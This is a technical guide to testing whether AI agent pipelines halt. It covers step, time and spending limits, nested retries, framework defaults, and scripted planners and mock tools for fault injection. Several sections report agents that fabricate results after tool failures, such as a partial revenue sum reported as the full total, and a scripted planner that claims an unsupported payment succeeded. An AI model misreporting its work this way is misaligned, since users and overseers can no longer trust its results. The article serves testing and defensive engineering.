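# Testing whether an AI agent pipeline stops correctly, using mock components and injected failures

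## What an agent pipeline is and the ways its run can end

An AI agent pipeline is a program that lets a language model choose actions, carries them out, and repeats until something ends the run. The planner is the component that chooses the next action, and is normally a language model. The tools are the functions and services it can call, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. The orchestrator, which programmers often call a harness, is ordinary code that connects the planner to the tools. It calls the model, runs the tools, counts steps and ends the run. Testing whether a pipeline stops correctly means creating, before deployment, situations where it should stop and checking what it does.

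Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, documents a run that nothing stopped in time. According to the retelling in Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial-services company was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent met a corrupted null value (the marker for an empty field), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and failing. Although nobody had attacked it, in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

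That is over $800 a minute, too fast for anyone reading a daily cost report to catch in time. Churchill argues that the company lacked a limit checked before each paid call, and that no amount of adversarial testing would have found the gap. That is probably true of simulated attacks, but a simpler test, which makes the formatting tool fail every time and checks whether the run ends, would have had a good chance of finding it.

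### One run, step by step

An agent might be given the task of paying invoice 4471 if it matches the purchase order. The orchestrator sends the planner a request containing the task, some standing instructions and a description of each tool. The planner replies with text, part of which gives the name of a tool, `get_invoice`, and an argument, 4471, in a fixed format. The orchestrator checks that the tool exists and that the agent may use it, and only then runs it. It adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the planner.

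A step is one request to the planner plus the tool calls that follow from it. Here, the second step fetches the purchase order and the third pays the invoice. In the fourth, the planner replies with a sentence for the user and no tool call, so the orchestrator ends the run.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes thirty design decisions behind such programs, drawn mainly from building one called Crewroom. It treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The model proposes a tool and its arguments, writes the answer, and signals whether any work remains. The orchestrator controls whether the call runs, how long to wait for it, whether to retry a failure, how many steps the run may take, and what goes into the record at the end.

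This division tends to break down over the signal that work remains. If the loop can end only when the model replies without a tool call, the model also controls when it stops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the code of a project called Bisheng. One function keeps calling a model as long as the model's replies end in a tool call. Whenever a reply requests a web search, the code appends the request to the message history and calls the model again. The function's `break` statement exits only an inner loop, and the outer loop has neither a cap on calls nor a timeout. The history grows on every pass, so each pass is also more expensive than the last.

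The function lacks an effective bound, which is a fixed limit that covers the whole repeated path regardless of what the planner or the tools return. Having a limit nearby in the code is not enough. Common agent frameworks supply limits, yet Hou and colleagues still confirmed failures of this kind in 47 projects.

### The endings

Stop logic is all the code that decides when a run ends and what happens to work in progress. Most pipelines need at least these endings:

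- The run finishes. Usually the sign is a reply with no tool call. Some pipelines give the planner a special finishing tool instead, so that the orchestrator can first check for background work still pending.
- It reaches a step limit. Crewroom's is about 100 steps. The setting goes by `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK and `max_iter` in CrewAI.
- It reaches a time limit, either on the whole run or on one wait within it. A model provider that never answers should trigger this one. Crewroom allows about ten minutes from the first failure if a person is watching, and an hour or more if nobody is.
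- It reaches a spending cap. The orchestrator has to keep this tally itself, during the run. On Amazon's cloud, as InfoQ (2026) reported, the activity log shows a model call within minutes, while its cost reaches the billing data a day later.
- A tool fails and the pipeline cannot recover, because the retries have run out or because no retry could help (a revoked password stays revoked).
- The pipeline requests human help. For the accounting agent, a note that it could not format the record and that a person should look would have been a perfectly good result. But a request for approval can wait for ever if nobody is there, so Joshi's rule for unattended runs is to refuse at once anything that needs an answer.
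- A person gives a stop command. An orchestrator that checks for the command only once per step can let one more tool slip through, so the safer design checks before every tool start and every request to the model.

Joshi's list also includes a safety stop, a limit on output length, and hooks, which are add-on scripts that can end a run. Other pipelines will have other ways to end a run, including some their builders have forgotten.

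Each run should record exactly one end reason, which states why it ended. Without it, a run that finished and a run that crashed look alike afterwards, and a test has little to check.

### Running on, stopping early, misreporting

Stop logic can fail by running on, by stopping too early, or by reporting an ending that did not happen.

The accounting agent kept running. In less dramatic cases, a run can fail to stop despite a limit that looks sound. Joshi's catalogue of corner cases includes a loop with several routes back to its beginning, one of which skips the line that advances the step counter. The code has a step limit, but a run that keeps taking that route never reaches it.

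Stopping too early usually does less harm than running too long, though abandoning a batch of payments halfway is still harmful. It can happen when the planner writes an introductory sentence beside its call to the finishing tool and the orchestrator treats that sentence as the final answer, so the remaining work is never done. It can also happen because some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a dead connection, which cuts off models that reason for longer than that before sending any text. Measures meant to stop an agent from running too long can easily make it stop too early. A limit of one step would have saved the financial company nearly all of its $50,000, but the agent would have reconciled nothing, so a test suite also needs cases in which the correct behaviour is to continue.

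A false report is harder to notice because the record an investigator would check is itself wrong. For example, an inner function can catch an error, so that the run is recorded as "completed" and the history looks healthy. In Crewroom, a reply whose connection closed without a stop reason appeared as a complete answer both on screen and in the stored conversation. Joshi also found commands marked as aborted that were still running.

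### Stand-ins and injected faults

Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool, `pay_invoice`, takes an invoice number and an amount, moves the money and returns a receipt. A test that calls the tool several hundred times shouldn't make real payments, so it uses a stand-in, meaning any replacement for a real component.

A stub, the simplest kind, gives the same fixed answer, "paid, receipt 001", whatever the invoice. A fake is a simplified working version with no bank behind it. It keeps a few invoices and a balance in memory, deducts each payment and refuses to pay the same invoice twice. A mock is set up with the calls the test expects, such as exactly one call, for invoice 4471, and none after the stop command. The test fails if the actual calls differ.

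A stub is enough to test whether a loop ends. You need a fake to test whether an interrupted run paid an invoice twice, and a mock is the natural way to catch a call that arrives after the run has supposedly ended. But programmers use these words loosely, and "mock tool" commonly means any stand-in for a tool, with canned or simulated results. The planner can also be replaced with a scripted planner, which returns replies the tester wrote in advance, without calling a model.

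Fault injection means causing a chosen failure at a chosen point to observe the response. With a stand-in, one line can make the third call to `pay_invoice` return an error. Fault injection also works on real tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents MCP-Injector, a layer between an agent and the real servers that host its tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting the two). For each call, the layer reads the tool's name and arguments and selects a fault, or none. It can forward the call to the real server and alter the response on the way back, for example by replacing characters or turning text into a number, and it logs what it did. A fixed random seed makes the schedule of faults repeatable, which helps with debugging.

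An injected fault may change only what the agent receives. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the agent received a corrupted result, but the underlying data was the same as it would have been after a successful call. This method works for studying how the agent reacts, but not for learning how the tool itself behaves when something breaks.

### Three questions and the parts each one needs

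Testing whether an agent stops involves three separate questions: whether the code halts, whether the model chooses to give up honestly when a tool fails, and whether the real tool stops its work when told to. A pipeline can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. All three need the real orchestrator, because it contains the stop logic, but whether the other parts are real or mocked depends on the question being tested.

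| Question | Planner | Tools | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code halt? | Scripted | Mock, with injected faults | The end reason, the number of calls, anything that started after the end |
| Does the model give up honestly? | Real model, over many runs | Mock or real, with injected faults | The final answer, set against what the tools actually returned |
| Does the real tool cease work? | Scripted | Real, in an isolated environment | The tool's own processes and data, some time after the end |

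A scripted planner is better than a real model for testing the code. A real model will often finish by itself after a few steps, so the run never reaches the step limit and the test passes without having tested it. A scripted planner can request the same failing tool forever. Pairing it with a formatting tool that always returns an error roughly reproduces the accounting incident and costs nothing to run. If the orchestrator ends that run at the limit, it will also stop a real model that keeps repeating the same request. Joshi relies heavily on this method. For 24 of the 30 decisions, the recorded evidence comes from scripted models alone.

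Testing whether an agent admits failure or fabricates an answer requires a real model, because a script only returns answers someone wrote in advance. A fabricated answer states as fact a result the agent never obtained. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs with injected faults, and between 6% and 26% of them, depending on the agent, ended in confident fabrication. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000.00, as the total revenue "across all rows". The true figure was $48,750. A check on the code alone would miss this kind of failure, because the loop ended without exceeding any limit.

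Such an experiment can also use real tools. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) uses paid commercial models with a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for hosting code, and injects faults at the boundary of the harness. Because the application is real, the experimenters can compare what the agent reports with the application's state.

A mock tool can't show whether the real tool stops its work when cancelled, because the mock does no work. A test that cancels a stubbed `pay_invoice` passes whatever the real service would have done. The tool must therefore be real, though the planner can be a script that starts one slow operation. The tester sends the stop command partway through, waits until well after the operation would have finished, and checks for its effects. The accounting agent, for example, could write directly to live billing databases. A limit that halted it at call 200 would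 have kept the bill small, but a database write already in progress might still have completed.

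## Listing every exit and limit before testing

"The run makes at most 8 requests to the planner" is a better requirement than "the agent eventually stops" because a ninth request is enough to show that the run has violated it. No test can prove that the agent never stops, since a run that is still going after an hour might stop in the next minute.

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. ("Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm.) Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the definitions exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). If a run breaks a safety property, it does so by some definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. But any unfinished run,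 however long, could still continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property. Since a test observes only a finite part of a run, it can refute safety properties but not liveness properties.

A count alone doesn't make stopping testable. Suppose the model provider never answers the third request. The run then respects its limit of 8 requests for ever and never ends. Adding a deadline fixes this, since a run that is still open when the deadline passes has failed. For the invoice agent, the requirements might be:

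- A run makes at most 8 requests to the planner.
- A run records exactly one end reason, within ten minutes of its start.
- No tool call starts after the run has recorded its end reason.
- A task that needs exactly 8 steps ends as "finished".

The last one catches a limit that cuts in a step too early.

### A counter that falls on every path

Tests cover only the runs somebody thought of. Showing that a limit holds for every run takes an argument about the code, and the usual one appears in Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Find a whole number that cannot go below zero, and show that every pass through the loop lowers it. Such a number cannot keep falling, so the loop must end. In an orchestrator the number can be the count of steps left:

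```
steps_left = 8
while steps_left > 0:
    steps_left -= 1
    reply = ask_planner(messages)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return end("finished", reply.text)
    messages += run_tools(reply.tool_calls)
return end("step limit", summary(messages))
```

The subtraction happens before anything can fail, so a failed step still counts even if somebody later adds an error handler that jumps back to the top.

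Nothing the planner or a tool returns may increase the number of attempts the agent has left. If a successful tool call reset the count, an agent that alternated between a successful read and a failing payment would never reach the limit. A developer might add such a reset in good faith, because a successful call can suggest that the agent is making progress.

The argument also holds only if the loop's calls to `ask_planner` and `run_tools` return, so each needs its own timeout. One reply can request many tool calls, so a limit of 8 steps doesn't limit the number of payments without a separate cap on calls. Helper agents multiply the number of planner requests. If the invoice agent starts one helper in each of its 8 steps, and each helper has its own limit of 8, a run can make 72 planner requests (8 by the parent and 64 by the helpers).

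Any sizeable program has too many paths to find from memory. Joshi ran a script over the syntax tree of Crewroom's main function, which carries a task from first message to last, and it listed 62 exits: 31 `break` statements, 21 `continue` statements, 4 returns and 6 thrown errors. The `continue` statements matter as much as the returns because the counter must decrease before each one that restarts the main loop. One design in Joshi's catalogue routes every ending through a single function, like `end` in the code above, that takes the end reason and writes to both the record and the screen. A reviewer can then search for endings that bypass it.

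Such a script won't find limits set elsewhere, which also belong on the list. The network library may retry by itself, the hosting platform may kill long processes, and a job queue may restart any crashed run with its counter reset.

### Exits that the model controls

The Bisheng loop exits when the model sends an ordinary text reply. But the code has no counter that decreases on each pass and nothing that forces the model to send such a reply, so this exit does not limit how long the loop can run. Most models will stop searching after a few rounds, which is probably why code like this works in demonstrations.

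Hou and colleagues describe two more cases, both in code that was meant to make an agent more robust but sets no limit on retries. In a project called LiteRAG, the planner requests a plan from a model inside nested `while not success` loops. If the program cannot parse the reply, it ignores the error and requests another plan. If it rejects the plan, it sets `success` back to false and tries again. The loop therefore continues for as long as the model formats its plans wrongly. In an NVIDIA template for a virtual assistant, a `while True` loop checks whether the model returned a tool call or usable text. If it returned neither, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, so the conversation grows slightly with each attempt.

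A limit can also cover the wrong path. For example, one agent might draft a payment report and another might check it and send it back. The drafting agent is limited to five turns each time it runs and always stays within that limit, but if the checker rejects every draft, nothing limits how many times the report goes back and forth.

### What a scan of 6,549 projects found

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for infinite agentic loops (IALs) by reading code without running it. It translates each Python project into a common set of facts, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, growing lists, limits and exits. The translation has to account for the project's framework, since two calls to LangGraph's `add_edge` can create a cycle without any visible loop. IAL-Scan then connects the facts into a graph and looks for groups of points from which execution can return to where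 it began. At this stage it ignores exits and limits, because it is looking for everything that could repeat.

For each cycle that an agent can reach and that costs money or makes stored data grow, the tool identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats, which might be a fixed number, the model's output, a tool result, an error or some outside state. It then checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters the remaining candidates but cannot add new ones. Finally, two of the researchers read each report independently.

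The scan covered 6,549 public repositories built with eight frameworks, about 33 million lines of code in total. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these candidates to 74 reports. The readers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six reports were false alarms, each involving a real loop whose limit was in an unusual place, such as a framework default of three iterations.

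| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool-call loops without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator loops | 5 |

Sixty-five of the 68 could run up model costs, and 19 could fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. "Confirmed" means that people read the code and agreed that no firm limit covered the loop, not that anyone watched it run forever.

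The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the 6,549, but that figure shouldn't be read as the rate of the problem, because the tool's recall, the share of real failures it finds, is unknown for the whole collection. To look for misses, the researchers gave the same job to a coding agent and to a language model prompted file by file, then checked 239 places that only these two had flagged. Seven were real failures. This check covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, and nobody searched the other 6,285 for misses. The filter also gave different results in two further runs on the same 340 candidates, keeping only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed failures, so the original run may well have discarded some real ones.

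The method also excludes loops that don't show in the code's structure, such as an agent that keeps rewording the same useless query. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline stops, but any loop the scan reports is worth investigating. A team without such a tool could ask a coding agent to list unbounded loops. The coding agent in this comparison raised 140 alerts, which included 50 of the 68 loops, but it timed out or failed on 75 of the 264 projects.

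### Retries inside retries

Retries were the most common pattern in the scan, and they cause trouble even when every one of them has a limit. In Crewroom, the code that sends a request to the model provider tries three times. The loop around it makes six rounds, with a wait between rounds. Joshi placed a relay in front of the provider that answered every request with an overload error, and counted what arrived:

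3 tries × 6 rounds = 18 requests

Neither number looks excessive by itself. The total was also hard to see from outside, because the chat display restarted its count each round and never got past "try 2 of 10", while the log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts".

The stated time limit was wrong as well. The three runs stopped after 258, 262 and 260 seconds, although the engine's log gave a stop time ten minutes after the start. Joshi then replayed the failure with a scripted provider to check what a user would have seen. Those runs lasted about 244 seconds, and the chat showed the same false stop time for about 230 of those seconds. Two limits applied to the failure, a maximum of five waits and a ten-minute deadline. The waits ran out first, but the displayed stop time was based only on the deadline.

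A test that checks whether the run ends within ten minutes passes here. So the specification should list the limit expected to end the run for each kind of failure, since it varies, and the test should check that this limit ended the run. An overloaded provider refuses requests quickly, so the harness soon uses up its tries. With a provider that never answered, an unattended run continued until the experiment's own cap ended it at 1,000 seconds. Crewroom's deadline for unattended runs is an hour or more.

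The same multiplication applies to tools. Suppose the invoice agent may take 8 steps and requests `pay_invoice` once in each. The orchestrator tries every failed call 4 times, and the payment service's client library silently makes 3 attempts each time. That allows 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 payment attempts in a run limited to 8 steps. If each attempt waits 30 seconds before timing out, the run can last 48 minutes. If the service takes the money but its reply is lost, the retries could pay the same invoice many times.

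Joshi's rule is that no layer retries a failure that another layer has already retried, but Crewroom breaks it. Following the rule means choosing one layer to handle retries, turning them off in the others, and writing down a single retry budget for the whole failure. Some failures should not be retried at all. Crewroom never resends a request unchanged after the provider has rejected it as malformed, and it treats a provider's instruction to wait more than about a minute as a reason to switch or stop.

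### What the frameworks do at their limits

Most frameworks have a default limit, but they differ in what they count and what they do at the limit. The LangGraph row below follows LangChain's *Graph API overview*, which documents the JavaScript edition; older LangChain documentation for Python gives the same default. The OpenAI row follows OpenAI's *Running agents* and takes its default from Tessl's hosted copy of the version 0.6.0 interface. The other three rows describe releases from 2025. Defaults change between versions, so the installed package's default is the one that applies.

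| Framework | Default limit | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 | Super-steps | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Turns (a model call and its tool calls) | Raises `MaxTurnsExceeded`, unless a handler supplies an answer |
| CrewAI | 20 | Iterations of one agent on a task | Asks the model for its best answer and returns that |
| AutoGen AgentChat (teams) | None | Turns taken by agents | If set, returns the conversation with a stop reason |
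| Pydantic AI | 50 | Model requests | Raises `UsageLimitExceeded` |

A super-step is one tick of LangGraph's scheduler. Nodes, the functions that make up the workflow, share a super-step if they run in parallel and take separate ones if they run in sequence. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. A reply based on the source code explained that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tools run in it, so the run had used about 34 super-steps.

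By that count, LangGraph's 25 super-steps allow about 12 model calls, which is close to OpenAI's 10. Adding certain hooks lowers that number because LangGraph turns each one into a separate node. Under a limit of 50 super-steps, a plain agent can make 25 model calls, but an agent with one hook at the start and another before every model call can make only 16. A developer who adds logging through such hooks could therefore cause runs to stop early without changing any limit. The reply recommends limiting model calls and tool calls directly (to 15 and 60 in its example) and setting a much higher super-step limit (200) to catch bugs.

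This limit doesn't apply to loops inside a single node. If a node contains a `while True` loop like the one in NVIDIA's template, the super-step never finishes, so the count doesn't increase and the error never occurs.

LangChain's help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, advises users to look for an unintended cycle. For complex graphs, it shows how to raise the limit, using 1,000 as the example. At that limit, a run stuck between two nodes would go around the loop 500 times before stopping. A limit also needs to be tested in the configuration that will run, because the setting may not take effect there. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the deployed copy of the same program still failed at 25.

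An error and a partial answer each carry a risk. If the run ends in an error, the caller may lose the work done so far. LangGraph's ordinary `invoke` call returns nothing when it hits the limit, so a developer who wants the partial result has to save the state along the way or end the run before the limit. An error may also trigger a retry. If a job queue restarts failed runs twice, a limit of 25 super-steps allows up to 75 in total.

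Partial answers are easy to mistake for complete ones. OpenAI's handler returns a prepared text in the same final output field that holds a genuine answer, so a program that reads only this field cannot tell them apart. The wording of its example text, "I couldn't finish within the turn limit," does make the problem clear. CrewAI's approach seems riskier for tasks like payments, because it asks the model to answer when the model may not have the information.

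AutoGen's lack of a default limit may help explain the 14 unbounded conversations in Hou and colleagues' scan, since a team with neither a turn limit nor a stopping condition keeps running. But a default limit evidently isn't enough, because LangGraph has one and accounts for 23 of the 68 failures, against AutoGen's 22. Microsoft now directs new projects to AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, whose limits need to be checked separately.

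### A template for a stop specification

The results of all this fit in a table with one row for each way a run can end. The invoice agent's might look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Trigger | Limit | End reason | Work in progress | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with no tool call | No tool call still open | Finished | None | The answer, with the receipt number |
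| Planner requests | 8 per run, including helpers | Step limit | Finish the current tool calls, start no more | "Stopped after 8 steps. Invoice 4471 is not paid." |
| Time since start | 10 minutes | Time limit | Cancel, then check for a payment | "Stopped after 10 minutes. Check invoice 4471 before paying it again." |
| Model and tool charges | $2 per run, checked before each paid call | Spending cap | Start no new call | "Stopped at the $2 limit. Progress is saved." |
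| Tool failure | 3 attempts in total, across all layers; 1 if the password is wrong | Tool failed | Keep earlier results | "The purchase order system is not responding. Try again later." |
| Approval needed, nobody present | At once | Needs a person | Leave the payment unsent | "Invoice 4471 needs your approval." |
| Stop command | Before the next tool call or planner request | Stopped by user | Cancel, then check for a payment | "Stopped. No payment had started." |

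Every limit needs a scope and either a number or a definite event. Without a scope, it is unclear whether "8 steps" includes steps taken by helpers, or whose attempts count towards "3 attempts". If nobody can fill in a row, the code usually has no limit there, and it is useful to find that out before running any tests.

The column for work in progress takes the most thought. When a run ends during a payment, the orchestrator may not know whether the money moved. Joshi uses separate labels for a call that never started and a call whose outcome is unknown, and the second label includes an instruction to check before repeating the call. Labeling both "failed" could lead the model to pay twice. The message in the last row is correct only if no payment had started, so the specification needs different wording for a stop that arrives after one has.

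The orchestrator should write these messages from its own records, because a planner cannot explain what happened once it has run out of steps or its provider has stopped responding. In Crewroom, the final line after a failure must use plain words, name the next step and confirm that the work is saved.

Two rows can apply at the same moment, for example when the eighth step ends just as the ten minutes run out. The specification should define which reason the pipeline records in that case. Otherwise the recorded reason will depend on timing, and a test that expects one of the two will sometimes fail even when the code hasn't changed.

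## Replacing the planner and the tools with stand-ins

Each row of a stop specification needs a test run that triggers it. A real model might go for weeks without sending three empty replies in a row, and a payment service won't fail on request, so testers write stand-ins that do these things on demand. The placement of a stand-in matters because the test skips all the code behind it.

Most teams already use stand-ins, but few use them thoroughly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much code the developers' own tests run in ten popular open-source agents. All ten test suites replace the model, but on average they run only 44% of the lines that depend on its output. They are weakest on the decisions that control the run. In a sample of 98 such decisions, the tests tried every outcome of 14 and never reached 62.

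### Where to make the replacement

The invoice agent has three convenient places for a stand-in: the tool function, the object the orchestrator uses to call the model, and the model provider's network address. A stand-in at that address is a small local server that uses the provider's wire format, the exact layout of requests and replies sent over the network.

| Place | Still runs for real | Skipped |
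|---|---|---|
| The tool function | The loop, the argument checks, the orchestrator's own retries | The outside service and the library that calls it, including that library's retries and timeouts |
| The model client object | The loop, the step counter, the tools | The model, the network, the parsing of raw replies, any retries inside the client |
| A local server | The whole orchestrator, including the client library | The provider and its model |

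Where the stand-in is placed determines how many attempts a test can count. In the earlier example with 96 payment attempts, a stand-in for the `pay_invoice` function would count only 32, because it also replaces the library that makes three attempts per call. To count all 96, the tester has to keep the real function and replace the payment service with a local server. Similarly, Crewroom sent 18 requests to an overloaded model provider, but a fake client placed above the layer that tries each request three times would have counted only 6.

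Some stand-ins, such as `FakeAgentDriver` in Instructor PHP's *Testing Agents*, replace the whole component that asks the model for a decision and interprets the reply. The scripts for `FakeAgentDriver` contain ready-made decisions such as "final answer" or "tool call", so a test that uses them can't check whether the real component would recognise a final answer.

A local server exercises the most code but takes the most work, because every reply has to satisfy the client library and each provider has its own format. Joshi argues that every failure scenario should run on every format, and admits that Crewroom's tests fall well short. They cover 187 of the 600 possible combinations of 150 scripted faults and four paths. The tool in Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* saves some of this work by recording real exchanges between an agent and its provider for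 later tests to replay. But a recording of a successful run contains no failures, so the tester still has to write those.

Shared helper code seems to let tests run much more of the code that depends on the model. The tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, run 93% of its model-dependent lines, the highest share of the ten agents. Its developers wrote reusable helpers that build valid model replies, fake models that play out whole exchanges, and local servers that stream replies as a provider would. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many mocks, but its developers built them ad hoc, and its tests run 57% of its model-dependent lines. Xiong and colleagues link the gap to the helpers. That is plausible, but OpenClaw is also about five times as large, which could explain part of the gap.

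If someone forgets to install the stand-in, the test will call a paid model. Pydantic's *Unit testing* recommends setting `ALLOW_MODEL_REQUESTS = False` globally to block real requests during tests.

### Scripting a difficult planner

A basic scripted planner needs only a few lines:

```
class ScriptedPlanner:
    def __init__(self, replies):
        self.replies = replies
        self.requests = []

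    def ask(self, messages):
        self.requests.append(deepcopy(messages))
        n = len(self.requests)
        if n > len(self.replies):
            raise ScriptExhausted(f"unexpected request {n}")
        return self.replies[n - 1]
```

The stand-in planner saves a copy of each conversation because the orchestrator keeps adding to the original list. Without a copy, every saved entry would show the conversation as it stood at the end. The copies let a test check what information the planner received after a failed payment.

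The obvious script for the invoice agent has four replies: fetch the invoice, fetch the purchase order, pay, and report that the invoice is paid. It checks that a normal task ends as "finished" but doesn't exercise most of the stop logic. Joshi placed a probe before each of the 62 exits of Crewroom's main function. The 65 general scenarios reached 16 of them, while the scripted faults reached 61.

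Planners that behave badly are therefore more useful. Two of them are easier to write as functions than as lists, where `n` is the number of the request:

```
def never_finishes(n, messages):
    return call(f"c{n}", "get_invoice", number=4000 + n)

def repeats_failed_call(n, messages):
    return call(f"c{n}", "pay_invoice", number=4471, amount=1200)
```

`never_finishes` tests the step limit. It requests a different invoice each time because many orchestrators also have a guard against repetition. Crewroom, for instance, warns a model that repeats a call and then stops it. If the requests were identical, that guard would end the run and leave the step limit untested.

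`repeats_failed_call` is paired with a payment tool that always fails, to test whether the retry budget carries over from one request to the next. The specification allows 3 attempts in total. An orchestrator that starts a new budget for each planner request would allow 24 attempts over 8 steps, even though each call would stay within its limit.

Malformed and empty replies test the code that asks the model to try again, which had no limit in LiteRAG and the NVIDIA template. For most model families, Crewroom repeats the request at most twice after an empty reply, waiting 5 and then 10 seconds. For one family, it ends the run if the first reply is empty, but prompts the model once more if the empty reply follows a tool result. A script should therefore send one, two and three empty replies in a row, both at the start of a run and after a tool call. Other replies worth scripting include a call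 to a tool that doesn't exist, two calls with the same id, arguments cut off halfway, and a promise to fetch the invoice without calling a tool. Each extra request should count towards the limit of 8. Testing arguments cut off mid-stream requires a stand-in at the network level, since a fake client object usually returns parsed replies.

One stand-in planner receives an error from `pay_invoice` but still replies "Invoice 4471 is paid." Many pipelines will record this run as finished. None of the ten other harnesses Joshi tried checked a model's claim at runtime when no tool call supported it. The invoice agent's specification requires a receipt number in the final answer, so this test checks that its orchestrator refuses to record "finished" unless `pay_invoice` returned one.

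Ready-made planners are convenient but can leave some behavior untested. By default, Pydantic's `TestModel` calls every tool and then gives an answer, so it always finishes. It also generates the tool arguments without using the task. In Pydantic's own weather example, it supplies a date in the past, so the code for future forecasts never runs. The library's `FunctionModel` avoids both problems by taking a function like the two above, but it needs a second function to handle streamed requests.

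### When the script runs out

Sooner or later an orchestrator makes more requests than the tester scripted, often because of the very bug the test is looking for. Fakes handle this differently, and the difference can decide whether the test passes. Suppose that a script holds three tool calls and the test is meant to check a limit of 8 steps:

| After its last reply, the fake | If the limit works | If the limit is missing |
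|---|---|---|
| Starts again, or repeats the last reply | "Step limit" after 8 requests | Runs until the test's own timeout |
| Raises an error | Error on request 4 | Error on request 4 |
| Returns a final answer | "Finished" after 4 requests | "Finished" after 4 requests |

A test can distinguish the two orchestrators only if the fake planner keeps making requests. A fake that returns a final answer is the most dangerous option because it hides an endless loop. The run stops normally after four requests, so a test that checks only whether it ended will pass.

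A longer script partly fixes this. Suppose the script has eight tool calls and the pipeline has no limit. A fake that raises an error when its script runs out will do so on request 9, which is the violation the test should catch. A fake that returns a final answer instead will end the run as "finished" after 9 requests. That is also wrong, but the test fails only if it checks the end reason or the number of requests.

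Libraries don't agree on a default, and some contain more than one:

- Temporal, which makes a platform for long-running workflows, provides a `FakeModel` that starts again from the first reply. So does the list mode of the fake in deepset's *MockChatGenerator*.
- `FakeAgentDriver` from Instructor PHP repeats its last step indefinitely. A helper function in AI SDK's *Testing*, `mockValues`, also returns its last value again.
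- In JavaScript, the `fakeModel` described in LangChain's *Unit testing* raises a descriptive error. The AutoGen client in Microsoft's *autogen_ext.models.replay* raises "No more mock responses available".
- LangChain has two fakes for Python that behave differently. `FakeListChatModel` starts again, while `GenericFakeChatModel` fails once its replies run out.
- *helper-mock.R*, a test file from an R package, defines a model that returns the text "Mock response" and the finish reason "stop" when its list is empty.

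In Instructor PHP, helper agents immediately return a final "ok" by default if the tester scripts no steps for them. The run in the earlier example would then make only 16 planner requests instead of 72, and the loops inside the helpers would never run.

A cycling fake, which restarts its script after the last reply, can hide a failure to stop. If the orchestrator wrongly makes another request after the final answer, the fake returns the first step of the task, so the run fetches the invoice and pays it a second time, then ends with the same message. The test catches this only if it counts payments. In Temporal's version for whole workflows, the main agent and its helpers also share one position in the script, which persists for as long as the worker process does, so a test that reuses the worker may start in the middle of the script. LangChain warns of a similar problem with a shared `GenericFakeChatModel`,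 but there the later tests fail, which is easier to notice.

Raising an error is probably the best default, with an explicit function for planners that should never finish. The orchestrator may still treat the fake's error as a provider failure, retry a few times and end the run cleanly, so the test should check `len(planner.requests)` after the run, whatever the end reason.

### Canned, stateful and model-simulated tools

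Tool stand-ins range from a fixed answer to a language model playing the part of the service.

| Kind of mock tool | Repeatability | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned | Identical every time | Minutes to write, almost nothing to run | Ignores its arguments and earlier calls |
| Stateful | Identical if each test resets the data | Considerable work to build and maintain | Follows the rules somebody programmed |
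| Model-simulated | Varies unless the simulator stores its answers | Little code, but a model call for most tool calls | Plausible and flexible, sometimes wrong |

A canned tool is enough for most tests of halting, but it misleads when the planner's next action depends on the last one. If the reply to a payment is lost and the agent looks up the invoice, a canned "unpaid" will be wrong whenever the payment went through. A stateful fake gives the right answer because a successful payment changes its data. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that building a reliable set of such tools usually takes substantial manual effort.

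Companies with hundreds of tools have therefore used language models to write the mock responses. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes mocks of 281 tools from the production catalogue of Dialpad, a business phone company. The live tools limited request rates, could have altered real customer records and often had no isolated test copy. Each mock keeps the original interface, and a language model writes the response from the scenario, the tool's schema and examples of real output. Ordinary code checks the inputs, produces failures on request and stores earlier responses.

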